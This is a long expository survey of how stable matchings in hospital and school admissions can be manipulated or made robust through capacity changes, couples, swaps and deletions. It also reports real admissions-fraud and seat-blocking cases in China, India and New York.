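When the hospitals propose, a second place can hurt h2. With one place, h2 makes an offer to d3, who accepts. With two, it also makes an offer to d2, who declines, and then to d1, who leaves h1 to accept. Then h1 offers the vacancy to d3, who leaves h2. This leaves h2 with only d1, its last choice, and an empty place.

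Sönmez used this market to prove that, under any procedure that always produces a stable matching, hospitals can sometimes gain by hiding places. With two places at h1 and one at h2, there are two stable matchings. If the procedure chooses the one that assigns d2 and d3 to h1, h1 can get d1 by reporting only one place. If it chooses the other, h2 can gain in the market where it has two places, because it gets d1 if it reports both but d3 if it reports only one. Some schools have hidden places from admissions authorities.

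Hideo Konishi and Utku Ünver found an exception in 2006. If a hospital always prefers more doctors to fewer and the doctors propose, an extra place never hurts it. The procedure runs identically with c and c+1 places until the extra place lets the hospital keep a doctor it would otherwise have refused. At that point all c+1 places are full, and they stay full because the hospital only lets a doctor go when a better one applies. So the hospital ends up with either more doctors than it would have had with c places or exactly the same ones.

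This protection disappears if the hospitals propose. Suppose there are two doctors and two hospitals, A and B, with one place each, and each hospital's favourite doctor prefers the other hospital. Both hospitals get their favourites. If A gains a second place, it also makes an offer to B's favourite, who leaves B for A. B then hires A's favourite, so A ends up with only one doctor, its second choice.

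### Adding or removing places for a chosen result

An authority may want to match a particular doctor d\* with a particular hospital h\* by adding at most ℓ places. Adding agents to match a chosen pair is NP-hard, but Gokhale and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for adding places. It begins like the one for deleting agents. The authority gives d\* one of the places at h\*, removes every pairing that would leave a rival doctor or hospital wanting to break up the pair, and finds a stable matching for the remaining doctors and places. If a rival hospital then has a free place, the goal is impossible. Otherwise, the authority adds one place at h\* for each rival doctor who has no job and gives the new places to these doctors.

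Suppose the authority wants to match d2 with h1 in Sönmez's market, where each hospital has one place. The only rival is d1. Once d2 has the place at h1, d3 gets the place at h2 and d1 has no job. One extra place at h1 is enough, because h1 can then take both d1 and d2.

Fewer additions are never enough, because each extra place gives a job to at most one unmatched doctor. Adding places at one hospital also cannot fill a vacancy at another, because it can only draw doctors away. In the market with two doctors, for example, no number of extra places can match d1 with h2 once h1 has a place, because d1 and h1 rank each other first.

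The problem becomes NP-hard if each hospital also has its own limit on extra places. Gokhale and colleagues prove this by starting from the problem of adding men and replacing each man with a hospital. The men already present become hospitals with one place and a limit of zero extra places. The men in reserve become hospitals with no places and a limit of one extra place. Choosing where to add places is then the same as choosing which men to add.

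Real hospitals have such limits, but not every real case is hard. The algorithm puts all the new places at h\*, so its answer is still correct if h\* has room for them. The hard cases are those where h\* is too small and the authority has to find jobs for the rivals elsewhere.

An authority that can only remove places can eliminate vacancies at rival hospitals, but it cannot get unemployed rival doctors hired. Gokhale and colleagues again find a polynomial-time algorithm when only the total number of removals is limited, and NP-hardness when each hospital has its own limit. They leave open how to combine additions and removals.

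For a complete target matching, all versions are easy, even with individual limits. As with adding and deleting agents, only part of the target has to be stable, and some doctors may stay without a job. Deleting agents was hard for this goal because the outsider had to choose which member of each blocking pair to delete. An authority that removes places can't remove the doctor, so it doesn't face this choice.

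The result may still be unattractive. Suppose h1 has two places and h2 one, and the authority wants d1 and d3 at h1 and d2 at h2. Then d2 and h1 form a blocking pair, because h1 prefers d2 to d3, so the authority has to remove d3's place. Now d3 has no job and would displace d2 at h2, so the authority has to remove that place too. The remaining matching is stable, but only d1 has a job.

### Places for everyone

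School authorities are more likely to care about all applicants than about one pair. Chen and Csáji (2023), in *Optimal Capacity Modification for Many-To-One Matching Problems*, ask where to add school places so that a stable matching has one of three properties: every student has a place, no other matching is better for some students and worse for none, or no other matching would make more students better off than worse off. They try to minimise either the total number of new places or the largest increase at any one school.

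Minimising the total is NP-hard for all three properties. Minimising the largest increase is easy for the first and third but NP-hard for the second. When the goal is to place every student, the authority can minimise the largest increase by finding the smallest k for which deferred acceptance places everyone after every school gets k extra places. Giving every school the full k is safe because extra places never leave a previously placed student without a place. However, this can create many unneeded places, and minimising the total is hard because the authority must decide which of them to leave out.

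In 2022, Federico Bobbio and colleagues studied how to add places so that applicants, on average, get schools as high on their lists as possible. With m applicants, even finding a solution within a factor of about √m of the best is NP-hard.

### When a hospital should change its list instead

A hospital that wants better doctors can report more places, report fewer, or reorder its preference list. Gokhale and colleagues show that its choice depends on its *peak*, the largest number of doctors it can get in any stable matching by changing only the capacity it reports. In Sönmez's market with one place at h2, h1 gets one doctor if it has one place and two if it has two or more, so its peak is two.

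| Hospital's capacity | Report more places | Report fewer places | Reorder the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the peak | can help | can help | can help |
| At the peak | never helps | can help | can help only if hospitals propose |
| Above the peak | never helps | can help | never helps |

A hospital above its peak always has free places. If the doctors propose, it accepts every acceptable doctor who applies, so the order of its list makes no difference. The order doesn't matter under any other stable procedure either, because by the Rural Hospitals Theorem a hospital with free places gets the same doctors in every stable matching. At the peak, the hospital has exactly as many applicants as places when the doctors propose, so it again refuses nobody. If the hospitals propose, the order can matter at the peak because it determines who gets the first offers.

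In Sönmez's market, h1 is at its peak when it has two places. If the doctors propose, h1 can't get any doctor other than d2 and d3 by reordering its list, but it can get d1 by hiding a place. Below the peak, reordering can be the best option, as Gokhale and colleagues show with an example of three hospitals that have one place each.

| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| d1 | h2, h1, h3 |
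| d2 and d3 | h1, h2, h3 |
| d4 | h3, h1, h2 |
| h1 | d4, d1, d2, d3 |
| h2 | d3, d2, d1, d4 |
| h3 | d1, d4, d2, d3 |

If everyone is honest and the doctors propose, h1 gets d1 through the same chain of refusals as before. If h1 instead moves d1 to the bottom of its list, it also refuses d1, who goes to h3 and displaces d4. Then d4 applies to h1, which ranks d4 first. With a second place, h1 would have got only d2 and d3.

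If a hospital has free places, it can tell that its capacity is above its peak, and it has no reason to lie about its list. A full hospital may be at its peak or below it, and can't tell which from that alone. If it is below its peak and always prefers more doctors, it does best to raise its capacity to the peak.

### Couples

In the cases so far, a stable matching exists whatever the capacities. There may be none when couples apply together for a pair of jobs. Suppose h1 and h2 have one place each. A couple, *a* and *b*, accepts only a job for *a* at h1 together with a job for *b* at h2. A single doctor *s* prefers h1 to h2. Hospital h1 prefers *a* to *s*, but h2 prefers *s* to *b*.

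If the couple gets both jobs, *s* can displace *b* at h2. If *s* works at h1, the couple can take both jobs by displacing *s*. If *s* works at h2, *s* prefers the empty place at h1. There is no stable matching, but adding one place at h1 makes it stable to assign *a* and *s* to h1 and *b* to h2.

In 1990, Eytan Ronn proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a market with couples has a stable matching. In 2018, Thanh Nguyen and Rakesh Vohra proved that a small change in hospitals' capacities always creates one. No hospital has to gain or lose more than two places, and the total stays the same or grows by at most four. A matching that is stable after such a change is called *near-feasible*.

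The proof starts from a fractional matching, in which a doctor may hold, say, half of each of two jobs, and rounds the fractions to whole jobs step by step. Finding a suitable fractional matching is believed to be hard, so the theorem guarantees that a small change exists but gives no fast way to find it.

Wu, Xu and Biró (2026), in *Capacity Modification for Matching with Couples*, reduce the increase in the total number of places from four to one, assuming that a couple accepts either two jobs or none. When their rounding procedure drops the limit on the total, at most two applicants (single doctors or couples) are still partly placed. All other applicants use a whole number of places, so these applicants must together use a whole number too.

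If both are couples and their fractions add up to more than one, together they use more than two and fewer than four places, so exactly three. Placing both couples fully takes one more. If instead one is a couple and the other a single doctor, they use two places and need at most three. If the fractions add up to one or less, the procedure places at most one of the two applicants, which takes at most one extra place.

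This limit can't be lowered to zero. Wu and colleagues give a market with three hospitals with three places each, four couples, and two single doctors. There are 19 ways to distribute the nine places without changing any hospital's capacity by more than two, and none of them allows a stable matching.

Smaller changes are enough if couples have simpler preferences. Suppose each partner ranks the hospitals, and the couple follows that ranking whenever only that partner's job changes. Suppose also that the couple accepts any pair of hospitals that the partners accept individually. This excludes couples who accept several cities but insist on living in the same one. Gergely Csáji and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, changing each hospital's capacity by at most one is enough.

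Under the same assumption, Wu and colleagues show that the authority never has to remove places. It never needs to add more than one place at each hospital, or more places in total than there are couples, and a fast algorithm finds where to add them. Sometimes it needs to add one place for every couple, for example in a market made up of several separate copies of the one with *a*, *b* and *s*.

An authority that can't pay for extra places may want to move existing ones between hospitals. Moving at most one place into or out of each hospital doesn't always make a stable matching possible, even with these simpler preferences. In the counterexample, two hospitals have two places each for one couple and three single doctors, and both hospitals rank one partner first and the other last. If the couple gets jobs, a single doctor is left out and can displace the lower-ranked partner. If the couple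 is left out, the lower-ranked partner can take the one free place while the other displaces a single doctor. This happens however the authority divides the four places within the limits.

For arbitrary preferences, nobody knows whether changing each capacity by at most one is always enough if the total may change freely.

### How large the changes are in practice

Wu and colleagues tested 96,000 artificial and reconstructed markets with 100 or 500 doctors. Of these, 12,830 had no stable matching at the original capacities. Adding one place produced a stable matching in 96.4% of those 12,830 markets, and none needed more than three extra places. Moving places between hospitals, changing each hospital's capacity by at most one, worked in all but 19. In the 6,087 unstable markets with exactly as many places as doctors, moving a single place was always enough.

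Markets with more couples needed changes more often. Among the markets with 500 doctors, 2.5% had no stable matching when there were 12 couples, compared with 35.3% when every doctor was in a couple.

Extra places didn't always help produce a stable matching. Wu and colleagues compared 12,000 markets of 100 doctors, each with 90 places and with 95. In 2,166 of them, a stable matching existed with 90 places but not with 95, while the opposite was true in 1,587. An authority that adds places for other reasons can therefore make a market with couples unstable.

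Adding one place could also give jobs to more than one additional doctor, which is impossible in markets without couples. In the markets of 500 doctors that already had a stable matching, most of which included couples, the best use of one extra place raised the number of doctors with jobs by 1.88 on average. The new place could make possible a different stable matching that also filled empty places at other hospitals. The tenth extra place raised the number of doctors with jobs by only about 0.7.

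These figures depend on what counts as a blocking couple. Researchers use several definitions, which differ when both partners apply to the same hospital. In one set of 30 markets, where couples accepted only jobs at the same hospital, every market had a stable matching under two of the definitions and none did under the other two. Under the latter two, the unstable markets in the comparison needed about five extra places on average and as many as ten. The main experiments used one of the more favourable definitions and artificial joint preferences for the couples.

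Large markets are also harder to repair. Among 500 markets with up to 30,000 doctors, the better method proved that 42 had no stable matching. Within a ten-minute limit for both steps, it found the smallest number of extra places for 19 of these and the smallest number of transfers for nine.

### Markets where everyone can have several partners

A stable matching may not exist even without couples. In *Stable Fixtures*, a version of Stable Roommates where each agent may have several partners, odd cycles in a stable partition can rule one out. *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings* (Glitzner, 2026) shows that an authority can create a stable matching by choosing one agent from each odd cycle of length three or more and raising or lowering that agent's capacity by one. Changing a capacity by one never removes more than one such cycle, so the total change can't be smaller.

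In the four-agent market of Gale and Shapley, lowering r1's capacity to zero amounts to removing r1. Raising it to two also produces a stable matching, because r1 can then be matched with both r2 and r3. Although r2 would rather have r3 than r1, r3 prefers r1 and would not switch.

Lowering and raising capacities require changing the same number of places, but they give agents different reasons to object. An agent whose capacity the authority lowers may still want another partner. Suppose 30 agents, who each want one partner, form ten cycles of three and rank everyone outside their own cycle last. Lowering one capacity in each cycle leaves ten agents alone. Any two of them would rather pair up than stay alone, so they form 45 blocking pairs under the original capacities. In each cycle, one of the two matched agents also prefers the lone agent to its partner, which adds ten more pairs, for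 a total of 55. If the authority raises ten capacities instead, there are no blocking pairs, but ten agents have one more partner than they wanted and may want to drop the worse one.

Glitzner counts two kinds of objection: an agent's wish to drop a partner and its wish to add one who is also willing. Raising one capacity in each odd cycle minimises the total number of objections and leaves no agent with more than one. Finding such a solution takes O(n³) steps. If the authority must respect the capacities the agents reported, minimising the objections is NP-hard, because the problem is then the same as finding an almost stable matching.

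## Breaking a pair or matching that is stable now

The second schemer in Professor X's group only wanted to avoid her last choice. Boehmer and colleagues call this goal *destructive* because the outsider wants a pair or matching that is stable now to stop being stable.

An organiser can use the same calculations to defend a matching. If even the smallest successful attack takes many changes, the matching is robust, and it will also stay stable if the lists contain a few mistakes or participants change their minds slightly. The size of the smallest successful attack is the counterpart of an unstable matching's distance from stability.

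### Two ways to break a pair

Boehmer and colleagues define the goal Destructive-Exists as ensuring that at least one stable matching omits the pair m\*w\*. *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings* (Boehmer and Boehmer, 2024) sets the stricter goal that no stable matching contains the pair. The weaker goal is enough for an outsider who can also influence which stable matching the organiser uses. The second schemer could not influence that choice, so she needed the stricter goal.

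In the example market, the pair m2w3 is in the men's best stable matching but not in the women's best. The weaker goal is therefore already met. The stricter goal requires one swap in m3's list, which puts w3 above w2 and makes the women's best matching the only stable one.

The pair m1w1 is in both stable matchings. Swapping m1 and m2 at the top of w1's list achieves the weaker goal but leaves the men's best matching stable. To separate m1 and w1 for certain, the outsider needs a second swap, which moves w1 to the top of m2's list. Then m2 and w1 rank each other first, so they are together in every stable matching.

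### Which methods carry over

Any method for matching a chosen pair can also be used to achieve the weaker goal. If a stable matching does not contain m\*w\*, at least one of the two has another partner, because otherwise both would be single and block it. Boehmer and colleagues therefore try every other woman as a partner for m\* and every other man as a partner for w\*, and choose the plan that needs the fewest changes. With Delete, they run the deletion algorithm 2(n−1) times.

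This is less useful than it seems, because the algorithm may break the pair with a single deletion, by removing m\* or w\*. For example, it deleted w1 to match m1 with w2. Boehmer and Boehmer require both members of the pair to stay. Under that requirement, no deletions can separate m1 and w1 in the example market, since they rank each other first. For markets in general, it is an open question whether there is a fast way to find the fewest deletions that separate a pair while keeping both members.

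With Add and Swap, breaking a pair is as hard as creating one. Boehmer and colleagues take the market they built from Clique and add a man, m′, who ranks w\* first. She ranks m\* first and m′ second. Since m′ would leave anyone else for her, she is matched with either m\* or m′ in every stable matching. Separating her from m′ therefore means matching her with m\*, which again requires finding a clique.

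The weaker goal is thus W[1]-hard for Add, and also for Swap, which can simulate Add. Unlike the original proof, this one does not rule out good approximations. Because w\* now prefers m\* to the displaced vertex men, they no longer threaten the match, and only the budget limits how many points the outsider can use. Boehmer and Boehmer use the same construction to show that the stricter goal is NP-complete for Swap.

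An outsider may also want to leave a particular woman single. By the Rural Hospitals Theorem, the two versions of the goal are the same here. For Delete, Boehmer and Boehmer add an imaginary man who ranks the woman first and whom every woman ranks last. She is matched with him only if she would otherwise be single, so running the deletion algorithm on this pair finds the fewest deletions that leave her single. To leave w2 single in the example market, the algorithm deletes m3. With Swap, the problem is NP-complete.

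### Breaking a whole matching

A matching is unstable if it has even one blocking pair, so an outsider who wants to break a stable matching only needs to create one such pair. For each man and woman who are not partners, the outsider counts the swaps needed to make each prefer the other to his or her partner, and picks the pair with the lowest total. This takes O(n²) steps.

With Delete, two removals are always enough, because removing a man and a woman who are not partners leaves their partners single, and those two then block the matching. One removal is enough unless everyone has their first choice. In the men's best matching of the example market, m3 prefers w1 to his partner, so removing m1 leaves w1 free to block with m3.

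Creating as many blocking pairs as possible is harder. Boehmer and Boehmer prove that deciding whether ℓ swaps or deletions can create at least b blocking pairs is NP-complete. Once a man's partner has moved down his list, he may be able to block with several women, so the outsider has to find changes that reinforce one another. The proof for Swap uses this to represent a clique. The outsider gets enough blocking pairs only by changing the lists of men who stand for k points that are all linked to one another.

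| Outsider's goal | Fewest swaps | Fewest deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A given matching is unstable | polynomial | polynomial |
| A given matching has at least b blocking pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A given pair is in no stable matching | NP-complete | open |
| A given agent is single | NP-complete | polynomial |

### Matchings that survive a given number of swaps

An organiser who can choose between stable matchings may want one that is hard to break. In *Matchings under Preferences*, Chen, Skowron and Sorge call a matching *d-robust* if it is stable and stays stable after any d swaps. They illustrate this with a market of four men and four women.

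| Man | Preferences, best first | Woman | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w2, w3, w1, w4 | w1 | m1, m2, m3, m4 |
| m2 | w3, w4, w2, w1 | w2 | m2, m3, m4, m1 |
| m3 | w4, w1, w3, w2 | w3 | m3, m4, m1, m2 |
| m4 | w1, w2, w4, w3 | w4 | m4, m1, m2, m3 |

There are five stable matchings. In the one that is best for the men, every man has his first choice, but one swap can break it. If m1 moves w3 above his partner, w2, then m1 and w3 form a blocking pair, because w3 prefers m1 to her partner, m2.

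In the women's best matching, {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3, m4w4}, every woman has her first choice, so a blocking pair needs at least one swap in a woman's list. One swap can only make her prefer the man she ranks second to her partner. That man prefers his own partner to her, so the outsider needs another swap in his list. The matching is therefore 1-robust, unlike the other four, but it gives each man his third choice.

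An organiser looking for a d-robust matching in a larger market cannot check every stable matching, because there may be exponentially many. *Matchings under Preferences* uses rotations instead. In the example, one rotation takes all four men from the men's best matching to their second choices. Two more rotations are then possible: m1 and m3 can exchange partners, and so can m2 and m4. Every stable matching in the example results from carrying out some of these three rotations in a permitted order.

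Each pair that could block after at most d swaps gives a rule about the rotations. Since m1 and w3 can break the men's best matching with one swap, the first rotation is required. It leaves m1 with w3 and m3 with w1. One swap in m1's list would then make m1 and w1 block, so m1 and m3 must exchange partners. For the same reason, m2 and m4 must exchange theirs, which leads to the women's best matching. In other markets, a rule may forbid a rotation. If the rules contradict one another, there is no d-robust matching.

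The method takes O(n⁴) steps. If there are several d-robust matchings, a linear program can find the one in which agents' partners are highest on their lists on average. But if agents may rank several people equally, finding a matching that survives even one swap is NP-hard.

No matching of two or more couples stays stable under every set of n swaps. The outsider can pick an agent whose partner is not at the bottom of its list and, with one swap, move the person ranked just below the partner above the partner. At most n−1 swaps in that person's list then make the agent and that person a blocking pair. A matching stays stable under any n−1 swaps only if everyone gets their first choice and no two agents rank the same person in the same position.

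The circular lists that Boehmer and colleagues used for their dummy agents reach this limit. If a man ranks a woman i places below his partner, she ranks him n−i places below hers, so making them block takes n swaps. (Boehmer and Boehmer state that n−1 swaps always break a matching, but their own circular market with 50 men and 50 women needs 50.)

### How likely random changes are to break a matching

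The smallest number of swaps that can break a matching is a pessimistic measure of its robustness when nobody is attacking. Boehmer and Boehmer therefore also ask how likely a matching is to remain stable after a given number of random swaps. This probability is the share of markets exactly that many swaps from the original in which the matching is stable. There are 12 markets one swap away from the three-by-three example market and 72 two swaps away.

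| Matching | Fewest swaps that break it | Stable one swap away | Stable two swaps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's best | 1 | 11 of 12 | 54 of 72 |
| Women's best | 1 | 10 of 12 | 49 of 72 |

The cheapest attack takes one swap for either matching, but random changes are somewhat less likely to break the men's best.

In large markets, this counting is *#P-hard*. The class #P consists of counting the solutions to problems in NP, and a polynomial-time method for a #P-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a matching market. Each condition in the puzzle names two true-or-false variables, at least one of which must be true. Finding one solution is easy, because all the variables can be true, but counting the solutions is #P-hard.

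The proof represents each variable as a blocking pair in the market. Removing that pair through swaps in the man's list or the woman's list represents making the variable true or false. Each condition becomes another blocking pair, which disappears only if one of its variables is true. When there are exactly enough swaps to make one choice per variable, the markets in which the matching is stable correspond to the solutions of the puzzle. The matching is unstable at first, so the proof does not show whether counting is equally hard for matchings that start out stable.

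Counting is also #P-hard for deletions, even when the aim is to leave one agent single and the smallest set of deletions is easy to find. An organiser can still estimate the probability by generating many random markets at the chosen distance and checking the matching in each.

### Experiments with random changes

Boehmer and Boehmer tested 544 artificial markets, each with 50 men and 50 women, because they had no suitable public data from real markets. In some, all lists were random. In others, agents preferred people close to them on a map, or rated everyone on several qualities that mattered more to some agents than to others. A few were extreme cases, such as a market where all the men had the same list and so did all the women. To include some robust markets, Boehmer and Boehmer added the one with circular lists and 80 random variations of it.

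In almost all the markets, a single well-chosen swap was enough to break the men's best matching, so the minimum number of swaps needed was of little use for comparing markets.

To test random changes, they replaced every list with a random variation, with variations further from the original, measured in swaps, being less likely. They repeated this 1,000 times for each level of change. In most markets, the men's best matching was stable less than half the time once the average change reached 1.2 to 1.8 swaps per list. These changes are very small, since a completely random list of 50 names is on average about 612 swaps from the original, and most swaps do not involve an agent's partner.

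The least robust market was the one with identical lists, where about 36 swaps in the whole market were enough to reduce the matching's chance of staying stable to 50%. In this market, the best man is matched with the best woman, the second-best man with the second-best woman, and so on. If an agent moves its partner down one place, it forms a blocking pair with the person who moved up. Of the 4,900 possible swaps, 98, or 2%, have this effect, so a rough estimate of the matching's chance of surviving 36 random swaps is 0.98^36, or about 48%. The most robust market, the one with circular lists, needed almost 200 swaps per list.

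Markets where people preferred those close to them on a map were less robust than markets with random lists. In the map markets, a man's second choice is often a woman who lives nearby and also likes him, so the two may be only one swap from blocking. Real preferences also have some structure, which suggests that the results for random lists may overstate how robust real markets are.

Boehmer and Boehmer predicted robustness well without simulation by counting the pairs that are one to five swaps from blocking and giving much more weight to the closest ones. The correlation between this score and the amount of change needed to reach 50% was −0.965.

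The choice of stable matching also mattered. In 49 markets, the stable matching in which partners have the best average rank needed more than twice as much change to reach 50% as the men's best stable matching did. Boehmer and Boehmer recommend this matching, which is easy to compute. They also computed the stable matching with the best score for close pairs, but judged its average gain too small to justify the extra computing time. In 77 markets, however, this matching withstood at least 0.6 more swaps per list, a large gain when most matchings withstand fewer than two.

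A matching that is no longer stable may still have only a few blocking pairs, and their number grew roughly in proportion to the amount of change. Matchings that reached 50% at the same point could differ greatly in how many blocking pairs they had. Among those that reached it at about 12 swaps per list, the average number of blocking pairs after about 61 swaps per list ranged from 23 to 44.

Single pairs were much more robust than whole matchings. On average, it took around 50 random swaps per list before an initially stable pair was in a stable matching less than half the time. One blocking pair makes a matching unstable, but the other agents can often be rearranged into a new stable matching that keeps a given pair together.

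### Preparing for particular changes

In the three-by-three example market, neither stable matching remains stable under every possible swap, but an organiser may know which agents are undecided. If only w1 is undecided, and only between m1 and m2, the men's best matching is stable whichever she prefers. If only m3 is undecided, and only between w2 and w3, the women's best matching is stable whichever he prefers.

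Gangam, Mai and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Robust Stable Matchings* for two complete sets of preference lists, such as those from before and after an expected change. They look for a matching that is stable for both sets. The lists that change between the sets can change in any way, not just by a few swaps.

The difficulty depends on whose lists differ. If at most one agent on one side has two different lists, a version of deferred acceptance solves the problem in polynomial time, even if everyone on the other side has two. An organiser can therefore prepare for all the hospitals revising their rankings at once, as long as at most one doctor does too.

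In these cases, if two matchings are each stable for both sets of lists, giving every man whichever of his two partners he prefers produces another matching that is stable for both sets. Gangam and colleagues show that this can fail when as few as two agents on each side have lists that differ between the two sets.

If p agents on one side and q on the other have different lists, their general method takes O(n^(p+q+2)) steps. With a hundred agents on each side, including two on each side whose lists differ, this is about 10^12 steps. Shuichi Miyazaki and Kazuya Okamoto proved in 2019 that the problem is NP-complete if everybody's list may differ.

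Finding a matching that is stable under two sets of lists can be harder than finding one that is stable in every market within d swaps of the original, even though the number of such markets is enormous. A d-robust matching has to survive every small change, so the organiser can consider each possible blocking pair separately and count the swaps needed to make it block. Two arbitrary sets of lists may have very different stable matchings, and the organiser has to search for one they share.

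In 2017, Begum Genc and colleagues proposed choosing a matching that is easy to repair instead of one that is hard to break. In such a matching, if any x agents lose their partners, breaking up at most y other pairs is enough to find them new partners and restore stability.

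## Interference in real admissions and job markets

Boehmer and colleagues cite surveys of bribery in college admissions in Bulgaria, China, Moldova and Serbia as evidence that outsiders interfere with real matching markets. But the bribes mostly bought exam results, not changes to anyone's preference list.

### Bribes for exam scores

In *Цена коррупции в секторе высшего образования* (a Russian translation of the article *The Cost of Corruption in Higher Education*), Heyneman, Anderson and Nuraliyeva collected surveys by student organisations in Bulgaria, Croatia, Moldova and Serbia. Depending on the country, 28% to 36% of students thought staff illegally changed applicants' entrance scores, or at least that this was possible. In the three countries with figures, 3% to 9% said some applicants bought their exam results. The surveys recorded impressions and were not coordinated, so they are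 a poor guide to how many places were sold.

Liu and Peng (2015), in *Corruption in college admissions examinations in China*, surveyed students of arts and related subjects. They put the "objective" level of corruption in the exams at 15.8% and the "subjective" level at 47.3%. Their companion study, *Determinants of Willingness to Bribe* (2015), examined bribes that arts students reported paying and found that the rank of the college helped predict who paid.

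A professor can sell a pass mark with or without a centralized matching system. China has a centralized system, but it does not guarantee stability. In *Chinese College Admissions and School Choice Reforms*, Chen and Kesten (2017) studied how it assigns about six million places among ten million applicants. Under the older "sequential" procedure, a college first considers the students who listed it first, so a student who listed it second can lose the place to someone with a lower score. Many provinces have switched to a "parallel" procedure, which groups a student's choices into bands and makes assignments final only after going through the whole band. Chen and Kesten place both procedures in a family that includes deferred acceptance, and they find that the reforms brought the provinces closer to stability.

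The model can still describe a bought exam score, but its per-swap prices don't match how the briber pays. If 50 colleges rank applicants by the same exam and a bribe lifts one applicant past 100 others, that is 5,000 swaps for a single payment. The briber also doesn't need to plan anything, because when applicants propose, moving up the colleges' lists never gives an applicant a worse place.

### Rewriting other people's lists

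Reorder has closer counterparts in practice. Chinese students enter their college choices online, and anyone with a student's password can replace the whole list. China Daily (2012) reported that police in Sichuan had arrested three teachers on suspicion of changing the choices of 13 students, all to the same vocational college, where one of the three taught. The students noticed, and the local admissions office restored their original lists.

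This attack required no knowledge of the rest of the market if the college had free places, because a student is assigned to the first college on their list if it has room, regardless of anyone else's preferences.

In other cases the aim was destructive. China Daily (2016) described a student who altered the applications of four classmates because they had done better in the exam. He was sentenced to seven months in prison, and the four attended the universities that had admitted them based on the altered applications. Xu (2024), in *Xinjiang student gets 18 months for altering classmates' college exam choices*, reported that a student changed the top choices of seven classmates in 2023. His lawyer said the student had tried to undo the changes, but the system had already closed. In another case China Daily covered, the admissions office said it would let the victim apply again.

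### Seats for people who do not want them

In the southern Indian state of Karnataka, a public authority allots engineering places in several rounds after an entrance exam. Places that remain empty after the last round go to the colleges, which may fill them as they like, and some colleges reportedly charge higher fees for them. A college can therefore profit if candidates who never intend to enrol accept its places in the last round.

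South First's *Karnataka engineering colleges accused of misusing students' login info to sell seats* (2024) reports that 2,625 students who got a place in the last round that year did not join their college. Many may have had ordinary reasons, such as changing their minds about the course. But 54 of them had places in some of the most sought-after colleges and said they had not entered any choices, in some cases because they were already going to study elsewhere. The authority also found that several candidates' choices had come from a small number of internet addresses. It suspected that middlemen had bought or stolen the logins of high-ranking candidates.

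In the model's terms, the middlemen *added* agents who had left the market and wrote their lists. Suppose colleges h1 and h2 have one place each, and three candidates finish the exam in the order z, a, b. Both a and b prefer h1, while z has already left to study medicine. Without interference, a goes to h1 and b to h2. If somebody logs in as z and asks for h1, z gets that place, a gets h2 and b gets nothing. Then z fails to appear, and h1 can sell the place to b.

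The login has to belong to a high-ranking candidate, because otherwise *a* would keep the place. With the top candidate's login, the middleman can be sure of getting the place without knowing anyone else's list.

Whether a and h1 now form a blocking pair depends on whose preferences count. The exam ranks a above b, but a college that wants the money prefers b. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) point out in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* that stability is relevant even when schools have no preferences of their own, because it rules out "justified envy". A student has justified envy if someone with lower priority holds a place the student would rather have, as a does in the example.

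The case has grown since 2024. According to South First (2025), a preliminary police chargesheet named an outsourced employee of the authority. The Enforcement Directorate (2025), a federal agency that investigates financial crime, searched 17 locations and reported evidence of widespread seat blocking and cash payments. It later attached property worth 194.6 million rupees belonging to trustees of one college trust, and Deccan Herald reported that the agency had found signs of 202 million rupees in unrecorded payments. These are investigators' allegations. South First's *How private medical colleges blocked and sold PG seats in Telangana* (2024) covers similar allegations against two medical colleges in a neighbouring state.

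### Seats that become free too late

Candidates can block seats without an outsider's involvement. In the Supreme Court of India's *State of U.P. & Another v. Miss Bhavna Tiwari & Ors* (2025), "seat blocking" covers candidates who temporarily accept a place and give it up once they get a better one.

The case began with two doctors in Uttar Pradesh whose first choice was radiology. In the first two rounds of 2017, one got a place in pathology and the other in paediatrics. Radiology places then became available in the final round, but the rules excluded the two doctors because they already had places. They complained that the radiology places had gone to lower-ranked candidates, some of whom had also taken part in the earlier rounds. The High Court in Allahabad found that 80% of the places had been filled in that final round.

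On this account, the organiser's rule created a blocking pair, by the official ranking, between each doctor and a radiology department. Excluding everyone who already has a place is a large-scale Delete action. It is meant to stop candidates from holding one place while they try for another, but it also excludes those who accepted their second choice in good faith.

The Supreme Court's directions, as Deccan Chronicle reported them, address this by letting candidates who have a place move to a better one after the second round, before anybody new can enter. The two doctors could then have taken the radiology places, leaving their old ones for others. The court also ordered penalties for seat blocking, such as loss of the deposit and exclusion from future exams. Exclusions remain contentious. Candidates went to the Delhi High Court (2026) after the authorities declared them ineligible for a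 later round because they already held places.

Uttar Pradesh argued that its deposits and bans had largely solved the problem. In 2024, 675 of the 1,640 candidates who got a place in the first round (41%) still did not take it up, compared with 11% in the second round. The state gave no comparable numbers for earlier years, so these figures don't show whether the measures worked. They also include candidates who simply changed their plans.

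The timing of extra places matters for the same reason. Uttar Pradesh added 74 places between the first and second rounds in 2024, and the Supreme Court has said that last-minute additions worsen seat blocking. When a stable matching is computed for everyone at once, a new place never hurts an applicant, but a place that opens after the best candidates can no longer change seats goes to someone with a lower rank.

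A joint procedure can prevent much of this. India's national engineering institutes used to run separate admissions. *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019) describes how they combined them in a multi-round version of deferred acceptance, covering about 100 institutes, 39,000 places and more than a million candidates. A candidate submits one list for all the institutes and can no longer hold places at two of them. Vacancies fell substantially.

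### Places that New York schools kept back

Before 2003, New York's high schools admitted students through three rounds of offers, replies and waiting lists. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth describe this system in *The New York City High School Match*. Almost 100,000 students could each list up to five of more than 500 programmes. About 50,000 students got an offer in the first round, and 17,000 of them got several, which left fewer offers for the others. In the end, around 30,000 students were assigned to a school they had not listed.

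Many schools also appear to have hidden places from the central administration so they could fill them later with students they preferred. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues quote a deputy chancellor who gave the example of a school that had room for 100 new students but declared only 40 places.

Reporting too few places is a capacity change, but here the schools made it themselves, not an outsider. The old procedure also did not try to produce a stable matching, so a school could expect to find students who wanted to come and whom it preferred to those the procedure would have sent. A stable matching leaves no such students, which removes the main reason for holding places back.

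The city switched to deferred acceptance in which students propose, and schools no longer see the students' lists. A school can still gain in theory by hiding some of its places, as Sönmez's example with two hospitals and three doctors showed. But Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak proved in 2009 that schools can rarely gain by misreporting in large markets where students list only a few schools.

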